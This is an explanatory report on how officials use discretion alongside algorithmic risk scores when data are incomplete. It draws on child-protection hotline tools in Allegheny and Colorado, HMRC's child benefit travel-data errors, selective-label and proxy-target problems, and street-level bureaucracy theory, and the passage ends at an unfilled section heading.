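# Human discretion in algorithm-assisted decisions when data are incomplete

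## What a human-in-the-loop decision is

In a human-in-the-loop decision, an algorithm provides information or a recommendation, and a person makes or confirms the decision. Child-protection caseworkers, judges, hospital doctors, recruiters and benefits officers in job centres all decide some cases this way. The algorithm usually supplies a risk score, a number computed from recorded data and used to rank cases by the predicted chance of some outcome.

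### A report to a child-protection hotline

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe how child-protection hotline calls are handled in one large Colorado county, where they ran a field experiment. When someone calls, such as a teacher worried about a pupil, a hotline worker writes down the allegation. On the next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, reviews the report. One member looks up the family's past contact with the agency while another types notes into a shared document. After someone reads the whole account of the call aloud, one member, typically the supervisor, opens the scoring tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the household and displays the highest score most prominently. The team then talks until everyone agrees.

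The county can screen a child-welfare report in, which means sending an investigator to the family, or screen it out. It screens in about 30 percent of reports. The investigator visits the home, interviews the people involved and can recommend services or, in extreme cases, the child's removal to foster care. Some families whose reports are screened out get a visit from the police or an offer of voluntary help, but many never learn that anyone reported them.

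All this happens fast. According to *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how child-welfare screeners use machine-learning scores, teams in a Colorado county that did not yet have scores reached their decisions after one or two minutes of discussion.

The best-known tool of this kind belongs to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which began using it in August 2016. Call screeners and their supervisors question the caller, look up the family in the county's databases, consider the score and then decide whether to screen the report in or out, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). The databases hold hundreds of items about the people named in a call, far more than a screener can weigh systematically, and the tool condenses them into one number. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the county meant the tool to help most when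 the call leaves the risk unclear. The county therefore introduced the score to make up for incomplete information from callers.

### How developers build a score, and how to read it

Developers start from past cases whose outcomes they know. For the second version of the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019) took 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each pairing one child with one report, and kept the 45,801 in which the county had sent an investigator. They added 451 features to each record, including the ages of the people involved, the type of allegation, earlier reports about the family, time in the county jail or on juvenile probation, and details from the birth certificate.

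The developers also had to choose a target, the outcome that the model would predict, and they chose a court-ordered placement outside the home within two years of the report. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that target partly because high scores could pick out families in custody disputes, where the same complaint comes in repeatedly. Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm, which is looser than the description in the 2019 method document.

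The next step is to fit a model, that is, to find the weights on the features that best reproduce the known outcomes. The developers of both the Allegheny and the Colorado tools settled on a method called the lasso. In its logistic form, which the Colorado tool used, the predicted chance *p* of removal is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

where each *x* is a recorded feature, such as the number of reports about the child in the past year, and each *b* is its weight. The lasso picks weights that match past outcomes closely but charges a penalty for the total size of the weights, so that features which add little end up with a weight of exactly zero. In Allegheny 126 of the 451 features kept a weight. The developers had set aside about 30 percent of the records, and they tested the fitted model on those.

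Last, they ranked the records by predicted risk and divided them into twenty bands of equal size. A child with a score of 20 is in the top 5 percent, and a child with a score of 1 is in the bottom 5 percent.

The bands are easy to misread because the steps between them are unequal. In the Colorado trial, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 meant 14 percent, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent, so the last five steps add far more risk than the first fourteen. The risk at a given score also varies by county. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports a 35 percent chance of removal at a score of 20 in Douglas County, also in Colorado. In Allegheny's test data it was around 55 percent. This means that 65 percent of the children with the highest score in Douglas County,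 and around 45 percent in Allegheny, stayed out of foster care for the next two years. The screen in the Colorado trial also displayed the percentage, but Grimon and Mills found that the teams seem to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

A model's accuracy is often summarized as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen case that ended in the predicted outcome higher than a randomly chosen case that did not. Random scoring would give 50 percent. The Allegheny and Colorado models both reach about 76 percent, so they are informative about groups of children but can easily be wrong about any one child.

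### Thresholds, false alarms and missed cases

To act on a ranking, an agency needs a threshold, a score above which it treats a case differently. Allegheny treats a report differently if it scores above 17 and involves a child of 16 or younger. A false alarm is a case above the threshold in which the predicted outcome never happens, and a missed case is one below the threshold in which it does.

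Vaithianathan and colleagues give the rates for their test data, which contain only reports that the county investigated. The approximate numbers per 1,000 such reports are as follows.

| | Child placed within two years | No child placed |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 113 | 125 (false alarms) |
| Below the threshold | 98 (missed cases) | 664 |

Slightly more than half of the flagged reports were false alarms, and the flag missed almost half of the placements. Raising the threshold would flag fewer families needlessly but miss more children, and lowering it would do the reverse.

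The model cannot determine the threshold for investigating a call, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is and how many investigators the agency has. Allegheny County's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county cannot investigate them all, and it recognises that an investigation burdens the family. But a child the agency misses may continue to be abused, and some of these children die.

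People also make both kinds of error. If a team screens out a report and the child later comes to harm, the team has missed a case, whatever the score was.

### Discretion, recommendation and override

Discretion is an official's authority to use judgment in choosing among permitted decisions. Lawyers have long argued over the word, and Christie (1986) observes in *An Essay on Discretion* that its users agree on little except that it has something to do with choice. He cites the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who held that public officers have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose among courses of action, including doing nothing.

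The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Christie also discusses, further divided discretion into two weak senses and one strong sense. In the first weak sense, officials have discretion when they must use judgment because they can't apply their standards mechanically. In the second, they have it when no one above them can reverse their decision. In the strong sense, they have it when the relevant authority has set no standards that bind them.

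The hotline team has discretion mainly in the first of these senses. State law defines abuse and neglect, and in Colorado it requires the team to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history with the agency. Within those limits, the team has to judge whether a particular bruise or empty refrigerator meets the standard. Christie thinks accountability matters more than whether standards exist, and that it makes sense to speak of discretion only where the person choosing has to answer to someone for the choice.

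*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a job centre to distinguish between a prediction, a recommendation and a decision, which people often confuse. The algorithm first predicts how likely an unemployed person is to find work within a set period, such as three months. It then uses that prediction to make a recommendation, such as a place on a training course. An employment officer reviews the recommendation and decides what the person gets. The officer may draw on facts that the algorithm never received, and may also draw on prejudices.

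An override is a decision that departs from what the score or recommendation indicates. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) defines it as a departure from a default policy, the rule that applies unless the official intervenes. The rule may come from an algorithm, a paper scoring form or a simple formula. In the homelessness services the paper studies, the default is to send a household to an emergency shelter, and the caseworker overrides it by assigning the household to transitional housing, which is scarcer.

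At the hotline, a team can override the score in either direction, by screening out a family with a score of 19 or screening in one with a score of 3. But "override" is exact only where there is a recommendation to reject. The Colorado teams had a score but no threshold, so a team that screened out a family with a 19 didn't break a rule or reject advice, and a researcher who wants to count overrides there has to choose a threshold first. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because a team that investigates a family with a score of 20 may have followed the score or may have decided when it heard the allegation.

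### Four arrangements

The phrase "human in the loop" covers set-ups ranging from trivial monitoring to involved interaction, according to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025). Four arrangements can be distinguished by what happens to a case if the official adds nothing.

In the first arrangement the official decides alone, either because no score exists or because the official doesn't see it. This is the baseline for judging the other arrangements. Grimon and Mills included it in their experiment. For a randomly chosen group of families, the tool's screen stayed blank, and the team discussed the report as it always had, with the same access to the family's records.

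Some officials receive a score as advice, as the teams did for the other families in the Colorado trial. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score, but nobody had to, and ignoring it had no professional consequences. Before the trial, trainers used examples to teach workers not to decide on the score alone. For instance, a child with a long history in the agency's files would probably score high, but the team should still screen out the report if the new allegation did not legally amount to abuse or neglect. The tool could not make that distinction because the new allegation was not among its inputs.

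In the third arrangement, the score triggers a default, and an official must give reasons for departing from it. Allegheny adopted this arrangement with the second version of its tool. A report above the threshold is marked for investigation, and a supervisor who wants to screen it out must override the default and document why. In 2019 this high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of reports. Another 4 percent, with scores below 11 and no child under 12, came with a recommendation to screen out. For the remaining 72 percent, staff saw a score on a bar shaded from green to red, with no recommendation. The same supervisor can therefore work under the second arrangement on one call and the third on the next.

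The default leaves the supervisor's authority intact but makes disagreeing take more effort than agreeing, because only disagreeing requires a written explanation, which somebody may later read. Theorists have also considered limiting how often people can override the algorithm. Tschiatschek and colleagues model an official who may alter only a fixed share of the algorithm's recommendations. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker with a limited number of overrides, who must decide whether to use one now or save it for a household that would gain more.

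In the fourth arrangement the system decides and an official reviews. A hotline run this way would open an investigation for every score above 17 unless a supervisor stopped it. Some writers call this "human on the loop", because the person monitors a process that would run without them. It can look much like the third arrangement on paper, but the two differ in whether anyone really considers the case before the decision takes effect. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning from Wagner and colleagues that people often "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do more. An agency can end up with the fourth arrangement unintentionally by giving its reviewers too many cases.

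### The claim in dispute

A common justification for keeping an official in charge is that the data are incomplete, so the algorithm's score reflects only part of what matters about a case, and a person can supply some of the rest. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes university advisers who learn about students' struggles and personalities in meetings, while the algorithm has only administrative records. It also cites research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable, so people with extra knowledge don't necessarily use it well. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) goes further and describes policymakers' habit of adding a human to address an algorithm's shortcomings as a trap.

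## How data can be incomplete, and which gaps an official can fill

An official who knows facts about a case that the algorithm lacks can fill some gaps in its data but not others. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, argue that the data behind almost any algorithm leave out some of the information that decision-makers have and some of what they are trying to achieve. Algorithms have "longer" data, meaning far more past cases than a person could remember, while people often have "wider" data, meaning more facts about the case in front of them.

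Data can have six kinds of gap, and some notation helps to distinguish them. Let *X* be the recorded features of a case, *U* the relevant facts that are not in any field of the record, and *D* the decision. *Y* is the true outcome the agency cares about, such as serious harm to a child. *T* is the proxy target, the measurable outcome that a model predicts in place of *Y*, such as a foster-care placement. A risk score estimates *P*(*T* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the target given the recorded features.

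| Gap | In the notation |
|---|---|
| Blank field | The record has a place for some part of *X*, but the place is empty |
| Unrecorded fact | A relevant fact belongs to *U*, because no field exists for it |
| Outcome hidden by the decision | *Y* is known only for cases that received a particular *D* |
| Absent people or situations | The past cases include few or none with an *X* like this one |
| Wrong or outdated entry | Some part of *X* is false, or is no longer true |
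| Omitted goal | *T* differs from *Y*, or the agency has aims besides *Y* |

If the official knows a fact in *U*, it is private information, and the usual case for discretion rests on it.

### Blank fields and wrong entries

In 2021 HMRC, the British tax authority, saw that it could match its Child Benefit records against the Home Office's airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The match produces a flag rather than a risk score, but it shows how a missing record can lead to a wrong decision. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy from Belfast and came home through Dublin. The UK does not check passports at the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return, and HMRC stopped the payments.

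A computer has to treat an empty field as something, and in this case a missing return counted as a continued absence. Developers of risk scores also have to choose whether to treat a blank as a zero, as the average value or as a clue in itself, and each choice gives a different score.

The travel data also contained false entries. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, HMRC relied on records that included unused airline bookings and wrongly suspended payments to around 13,700 families.

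Officials could have caught many of these errors, because a second record often contradicted the first. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC first checked its payroll system for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRCs use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). This check cleared 12 percent of the matches, and those families kept their payments. HMRC dropped the early check when it began the wider rollout in August 2025, and far more eligible claimants then had their payments suspended, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. A payroll lookup takes access and time more than judgment, though, and a computer could do it too. Judgment matters more for a parent with no job, who isn't in the payroll records and has to prove residence some other way.

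A bad entry is harder to notice when it is behind a risk score. The Colorado teams were not told why a score was high or low, so they would not have seen a blank or an error among several hundred features. They could look up nearly all the same information themselves, but a false entry misleads a person who reads it as well as distorting the score. An official usually needs conflicting information to notice the error, such as a caller's remark that the violent partner in the file moved out a year ago. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) includes resolving missing or conflicting information among the tasks for which public officials need discretion. Officials may also notice that the score itself is implausible, as call screeners in Allegheny County had the chance to do when a software fault produced wrong scores.

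Some missing data don't affect a score but make its accuracy harder to check. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a tool much like the Colorado one in another large county in the western United States. Race was missing for 44 percent of the children in the data. The model does not use race, so the scores are unaffected, but anyone checking whether they are equally accurate for Black and white children has to work around the missing entries, a problem that a screening team can't fix.

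### The missing allegation

The Colorado tool leaves out the new allegation, which is what the team must judge by law. It does so partly because the text of a new report never reaches the state servers where the developers built the model and compute the scores. The tool that Haim and Vaithianathan study has 460 features and, by design, also excludes the current report.

This matters because child-protection law is about conduct. An agency can generally step in when someone has harmed a child or created a substantial risk of imminent harm, and the team has to compare the allegation with that definition. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that without the allegation, the tool has no legal criterion to act on. They also note in its favour that risk is the main legal standard in screening, and that the model predicts removal, a later decision that officials make with many more facts and a fuller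 legal basis. The score may therefore indirectly reflect some of the legal standard.

It can do so only on average, however. For any family history *X*, the score averages over all the allegations that families with that history have attracted:

$$P(T=1 \mid X) = \sum_u P(T=1 \mid X, U=u)\,P(U=u \mid X)$$

Suppose that, among families with a certain history, one report in ten alleges something grave and leads to removal half the time, while the other nine lead to removal 5 percent of the time. A well-made model based only on that history gives every family the average risk, which is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent. That is far too low for the grave reports and nearly twice the true figure for the rest. The estimate is correct for the group as a whole, but anyone who has heard the call can estimate an individual family's risk more accurately.

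The gap is widest for families the agency has never dealt with. In the Colorado trial, 71 percent of the children had some family history with the agency, and most of the model's predictive power comes from that history. For the other 29 percent, the score is based on the remaining data, such as the ages of the people in the household. A low score for one of these children means that past children with similarly little data seldom entered foster care, and it provides no evidence about the new complaint.

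An official can notice and fill this gap more easily than any other. The hotline team hears the allegation before it sees the score, but it hears only the caller's version. A teacher may have misread a bruise, and neither the team nor the model has information about what happens in the home at night. An investigator learns some of this later, on a visit. In Michigan, the best investigators gather facts on the visit that the algorithm lacks and act on them, according to SODAS's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions in Multistage Systems* (2026), the abstract of a lecture by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. An official's advantage therefore depends on the stage of the case, and the hotline team has only the call and the files when it decides.

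### Outcomes hidden by past decisions

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court, so the records contain this outcome only for released defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, where "label" is the machine-learning term for a known outcome. Medical researchers had long known a version of it as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors confirm who has the disease only among the patients they chose for a definitive examination.

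A small example shows how much can be missing. Suppose that 200 defendants come before a court, the judges release 100 of them, and 20 of those fail to appear for trial. Let *D* = 1 mean release, let *Y* = 1 mean that the defendant would fail to appear if released, and let *q* be the unknown failure rate among the 100 detained defendants, had the judges released them too. Then

$$P(Y=1) = \underbrace{0.20 \times 0.5}_{\text{released}} + \underbrace{q \times 0.5}_{\text{detained}}$$

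If all the detained defendants would have come back, *q* is 0 and the overall rate is 20 out of 200, or 10 percent. If none would have, *q* is 1 and the rate is 120 out of 200, or 60 percent. The records are consistent with every figure in between. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, because 200,000 defendants in the same proportions would give the same result. The 20 percent rate among released defendants is right for the whole group only if the detained defendants were no riskier, on average, but the purpose of the hearing is to detain the riskier ones.

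A model fit to the released defendants has the same defect. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the agency wants *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of failure for anyone with features *X*, but the model estimates *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance for someone with those features whom a judge also decided to release. For example, judges might release young men charged with theft only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them, and most of those released might then return for trial. If the record has no field for relatives, the model will give a low risk score to every young man charged with theft, including those who came alone.

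Analysts can't repair this by giving each detained defendant the outcome of a released one with a similar record. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the judge may have seen something that the record lacks, so two defendants who look alike on paper may differ in whatever led the judge to detain one and release the other. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, instead have analysts state how large that hidden difference could be, and then calculate a range. In the example, an analyst might assume that detained defendants would fail at least as often as released ones, but by no more than 20 percentage points. Then *q* lies between 20 and 40 percent, and the overall rate lies between 20 and 30 percent. This narrower range is reliable only if the assumption is. When Rambachan and colleagues applied the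 method to personal loans at a large Australian bank, changing the assumption substantially changed which applicants counted as low risk.

Selective labels also undermine claims about accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that a figure based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people judges refused to release would not have reoffended. The same problem arises in child protection, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as foster-care placement, only for reports they screened in (*Ground(less) Truth*, 2023). This is why the Allegheny developers kept only investigated reports.

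An official is badly placed to fill this gap, because experience with the same missing outcomes can make officials more confident without making them more accurate. The judge knows more than the model about why each defendant stayed in jail, but has seen outcomes only for the same 100 people who were released, 20 of whom failed to return. If the judge wrongly believes that defendants who avoid eye contact will run, and detains them all, the judge will never see a case that corrects the belief. Similarly, a hotline supervisor hears again about families the team screened out only if someone makes another report.

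Courts and agencies can learn more than an individual official can. Some judges are more lenient than others, and some courts assign cases more or less at random, so the lenient judges' records include outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have detained. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe how researchers use this variation to compare algorithms with judges. The comparison requires a statistician and many judges' records, which an official deciding a single case does not have.

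### Outcomes changed by past decisions

A decision can also change the outcome. Suppose an investigator visits a family and arranges treatment for a parent's addiction, and the child suffers no further harm. The record then shows a high-risk history followed by a good result. A model fitted to many such records will give similar families low risk scores, and a team that trusts the scores may stop sending the help that produced the good results. Zhang and Coston (2026) call this decision dependency in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*

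Let *D* = 1 now mean that the team sends an investigator. Let *Y*₀ be what would happen to the child if the team screened the report out, and *Y*₁ what would happen if it investigated. To decide whom to visit, the team needs to know the risk without a visit, *P*(*Y*₀ = 1 | *X*). But the records mix the two outcomes, in proportions that depend on which reports past teams investigated.

One remedy is to fit the model only to children whose reports the agency screened out. It works if every kind of family had some chance of being screened out, and if

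$$P(Y_0=1 \mid X) = P(Y=1 \mid X, D=0)$$

This equation requires that, among families with the same recorded features, past decisions were unrelated to how the child would have fared, which means that past officials did not act on useful private information. This is a problem for anyone who defends discretion on the ground that officials know more than the record. The better their private information was, the less reliable this remedy is, and the more the training data reflect facts that no field records. The remedy is also unavailable when the target is foster care, because the agency seldom learns that outcome for families it screened out. Developers would have to predict something else, such as another report, which the Allegheny team had tried as a target and dropped.

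Few officials could detect decision dependency from a score, and many analysts may miss it too. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predictive models in child welfare, health care and employment. Without guidance, the six earlier models never corrected for decision dependency in the child-welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23 percent of their answers. Another 57 percent of the newer models' answers mentioned the problem but contained code that didn't correct it. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 percent of the answers handled it correctly.

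### People and situations outside the past cases

The formula behind a score returns a number for any set of features, including combinations that rarely occurred in the training data. In the extreme case, judges have always detained people facing a particular charge, so the data contain no outcomes for them and the model has to extrapolate from defendants facing other charges. Rambachan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

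The same gap can develop gradually as data age. The developers of both western tools used reports from 2010 to 2014, so neither model was trained on reports from the pandemic. Yet the Colorado trial began in November 2020, and the county that Haim and Vaithianathan study introduced its tool in December 2021. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the tool's effect on decisions faded over time. They suggest, as one possible reason, that its predictions became less accurate as people's behaviour changed after Covid-19. In Colorado, however, Grimon and Mills found that, among families whose scores the teams never saw, children with higher scores still went on to have more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment. The model therefore still had some predictive value there, though this finding doesn't show how much accuracy it had lost.

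Officials are better at noticing a strange case than a slow change. Someone in Belfast could have told HMRC that people there fly home through Dublin. Saxena and Guha cite the theory of street-level algorithms, according to which officials can reflect on a novel case as they decide it, whereas an algorithm makes an illogical decision and can improve only after new data arrive. An official can also ask what a rule is for and apply it to circumstances its writers never imagined. But an official who has never met such a family may recognise that the case is new and still not know how it will turn out, because the official has no past outcomes to go on either. It is also almost impossible for an official who reads a few reports a morning to see a gradual shift in who calls the hotline or in what a given history implies, so the agency has to find it by comparing recent scores with recent outcomes.

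### Goals that the target leaves out

The Colorado developers used foster-care placement as a proxy for harm because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own files, even though officials have some discretion over placements. Some children who are harmed stay at home, and two equally endangered children may receive different placement decisions because different officials handled their cases. Placement does track harm to some extent. In the Colorado trial, children who entered foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children on an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment. This is a clear difference between the groups, but placement could still be a poor indicator of harm for many individual children.

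Errors in a proxy do the most damage when they follow a pattern. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker, because the relationship between spending and need differed by race. Arrest is also an imperfect stand-in for offending, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that the mismatch between the two isn't random. A doctor may well notice that a patient is sicker than the score indicates and correct for it in that case, but the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of patients. Distortion in an arrest record affects the judge who reads it as well as the model that uses it.

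Even a perfect measure of harm would leave out other things the agency is supposed to care about. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term omitted payoff bias for the error of evaluating or guiding a decision by one predicted outcome when the decision-maker has several legitimate aims. They contrast pre-trial release with sentencing. Release is supposed to depend on whether the defendant will flee or endanger the public, so a prediction of those outcomes covers most of what the judge has to decide. Sentencing also depends on culpability, remorse and what society thinks the offender deserves. An algorithm could therefore predict reoffending better than any judge and still recommend worse sentences.

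Child protection is closer to sentencing in this respect. A needless investigation often stigmatises a family, and an agency has to weigh keeping families together against protecting children. Officials know these aims from their training and the statute, so they can notice that the score ignores them and consider them when making the decision. But what officials add varies from person to person. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. An official who fills this gap may be following the law's purposes or a personal view of them, and people can seldom tell which from the decision alone.

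### Predicted risk and the benefit of intervening

A high risk of harm is not the same as a large benefit from a visit. In the notation for past decisions, the benefit of investigating a family is the difference between two risks:

$$B = P(Y_0=1 \mid X,U) - P(Y_1=1 \mid X,U)$$

Suppose an agency has one free investigator and two families it could visit. In the first family, the chance of serious harm to a child is 50 percent without a visit and 46 percent with one, perhaps because caseworkers have already tried everything they can offer. In the second, a visit would lower the chance from 20 percent to 8 percent, because the parents would accept help that nobody has yet proposed. The agency prevents more harm by visiting the second family, although a score that correctly ranked the families by risk would put the first well ahead.

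According to Haim and Vaithianathan, agencies usually have to establish whether their involvement would reduce future harm and what different interventions would achieve. A score that predicts a child's removal from home measures neither. Grimon and Mills think the Colorado teams may have weighed benefit as well as risk, because this would help explain why children fared better even though the teams did not investigate more of those with high scores.

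A team does have facts that bear on whether a visit would help. It may learn from the call that a grandmother has moved in, or read in the notes that the mother refused every service after the last three visits. But nobody sees both *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ for the same child. If the team investigates and the child is safe a year later, the visit may have prevented harm or may have been unnecessary, and the caseworker cannot tell which. To find out which visits help, an agency has to compare similar families that it treated differently, ideally after assigning the treatment at random.

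## Discretion in street-level bureaucracies and what computers do to it

Scholars of government studied how officials use discretion long before officials had risk scores. They found several reasons why officials decide so much for themselves. One is that officials know facts that the rules and records leave out, but this is often not the main reason.

### Weber's official and Lipsky's

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described an official who applies general rules to each case without regard to the person concerned. Two applicants with the same facts in their files get the same decision, whichever official handles the case. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, liken such an organisation to a machine that takes in cases and delivers consistent decisions, which is also what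 people hope for from an algorithm. They add that Weber meant this description as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model for comparison with real organisations, and that none fully matches it.

Real agencies depart from the model most visibly where they meet the public. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky examined police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public officials who are in constant direct contact with citizens and decide their cases. They work with a good deal of independence and can greatly affect those citizens' lives.

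Lipsky (1980) argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that street-level officials make public policy as well as carry it out, because an agency's policy is in practice the sum of what its officials do. Prison guards, for example, used to report inmates for "silent insolence". No rule could define a dirty look, so the guards' own judgment of what counted as one was effectively the prison's policy. Hupe (2013) likewise writes in *Dimensions of Discretion* that a policy takes its final shape at street level.

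### Why more rules do not remove discretion

Lipsky gives several reasons why detailed rules don't eliminate this discretion. Some situations are too complicated to cover with instructions written in advance, such as a police officer's encounter with a hostile stranger. Others call for someone to observe a person and respond, as when a court considers the circumstances of a particular offence. These reasons resemble the case for letting an official correct a risk score, because they too depend on facts that nobody could have listed beforehand.

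Lipsky's other reasons for discretion have little to do with what officials know. One is that rules can become too numerous to follow. Welfare departments had encyclopedic regulations that changed constantly, and police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law, so staff in both jobs chose which rules to enforce. Adding another rule gives them one more to choose from. Discretion also boosts officials' self-regard and encourages clients to think that the official can help them, whether or not that is true.

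The public's expectations also conflict. People want a judge to treat everyone alike but also to hear each case on its own merits. Some residents want the police to be impartial, while others want them to clear certain people off certain streets. An official who cannot satisfy everyone has to choose, and more information about the case would not settle the choice.

Officials also defend the discretion they have, with very different results. Rules at US Veterans Administration hospitals barred doctors from treating outpatients, except those about to be admitted. When the administration began to allow outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients under the new policy in five months, and its cases under the old exception fell from 122 to 73. Lipsky infers that doctors had been using the exception to treat people who needed care but not a bed.

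Staff at the Boston Housing Authority used similar loopholes to resist racial integration. A rule the authority adopted in December 1968 required them to offer applicants places only in the three housing projects with the most vacancies, and to move anyone who refused to the bottom of the waiting list. Many staff objected to placing people where they did not want to live, and were especially concerned for their traditional clients, elderly poor white people in the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. So many files went missing in the confusion that staff could help an applicant just by finding their file. Some managers showed unwelcome applicants only unattractive or unsafe flats.

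The doctors and the housing staff could both have defended themselves by saying that they understood their clients better than the rule-makers did. The doctors were probably right about their patients. The housing staff may also have known their favoured applicants well, but they used that knowledge in ways that kept the projects segregated.

### How officials cope with too much work

Lipsky thought that most street-level jobs come with too little time and staff, and that demand grows whenever an agency offers more. In the big cities of the 1960s, lower courts handled tens of thousands of cases a year. Officials in this position have so many cases that they act without even considering whether it would be worth finding out more. Lipsky's officials therefore often decide on little information themselves, whereas the argument from incomplete data contrasts an incomplete record with a well-informed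 official.

Street-level bureaucrats cope by developing what Lipsky calls simplifications and routines. A simplification is a mental category that makes a confusing situation easier to understand, and a routine is a habitual way of handling a task. Some routines ration the service by making it unpleasant or expensive to use. Lipsky's examples include welfare procedures that kept down the number of recipients and a system for reporting housing violations in New York City that hardly anyone could understand. When the police made little effort to investigate burglaries, people reported fewer of them. This rationing also leaves gaps in the data, because unreported burglaries never enter the records that someone might later use to build a model.

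Other routines sort people. Police officers learned to pick out a potential attacker by his walk, his clothes or his race. Schools placed children in ability tracks early, and teachers then expected more of some than of others. When something went wrong, police and teachers looked first at people with bad records. Lipsky predicted that officials would use such precautions more often than the danger warranted, because they could not tell which encounter would turn violent, a mistake could kill them, and their superiors rarely punished excessive caution. They would set a low threshold for suspicion and accept many false alarms to avoid one missed case.

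Officials also passed decisions to other people. Juvenile-court judges acted on reports from police and probation officers without examining them closely, so those officers effectively decided the cases. This happened decades before critics began to worry that judges would accept a computer's conclusions in the same way.

Lipsky believed that officials would simplify even if none of them were prejudiced, because they could not get through the work otherwise. But in a society full of racial and class stereotypes, officials use those stereotypes to categorise clients. Clients then see bias in what officials consider a neutral and reasonable response to a heavy workload. Officials' predictions can also come true because officials act on them. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will have more confrontations there, which seems to justify the patrols.

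Lipsky says that differences in officials' social backgrounds don't explain this well. He cites research that found doctors' immediate working environment was more important than their education. If he is right, an agency can't fix the problem just by hiring different people. It also can't assume that putting someone in charge of a score means they will use private information. The Colorado hotline teams that decided cases after one or two minutes of discussion had little time to consider how a family differed from its category.

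### Arbitrary decisions and moral judgment

Reformers have sometimes limited discretion and sometimes expanded it. Lipsky describes health planners who wrote a fixed procedure so that untrained ambulance dispatchers could identify emergencies, and others who wanted to replace untrained admission clerks with professionals who would use their judgment.

The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that officials need discretion to do justice in individual cases, but that American agencies had given them far more than they needed, which left room for arbitrary and unequal treatment. He wanted agencies to limit discretion, to guide its use within those limits through published rules, reasons and precedents, and to have someone else review the results. Allegheny County's requirement that supervisors give written reasons for overriding a high-risk default is the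 sort of measure he had in mind, since a reviewer can check those reasons.

Written reasons do not determine what an official cares about, however. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka argues that rules leave officials with moral choices, such as how much time to give one distressed client while others wait, rather than making them extensions of the rulebook. Daily pressure can also narrow their judgment until they become indifferent, suspect everyone of cheating or try to rescue everyone they meet. Officials can still supply the goals a risk score leaves out, but one who has come to see every parent as a threat will weigh those goals badly and may not notice.

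### Crozier's maintenance workers

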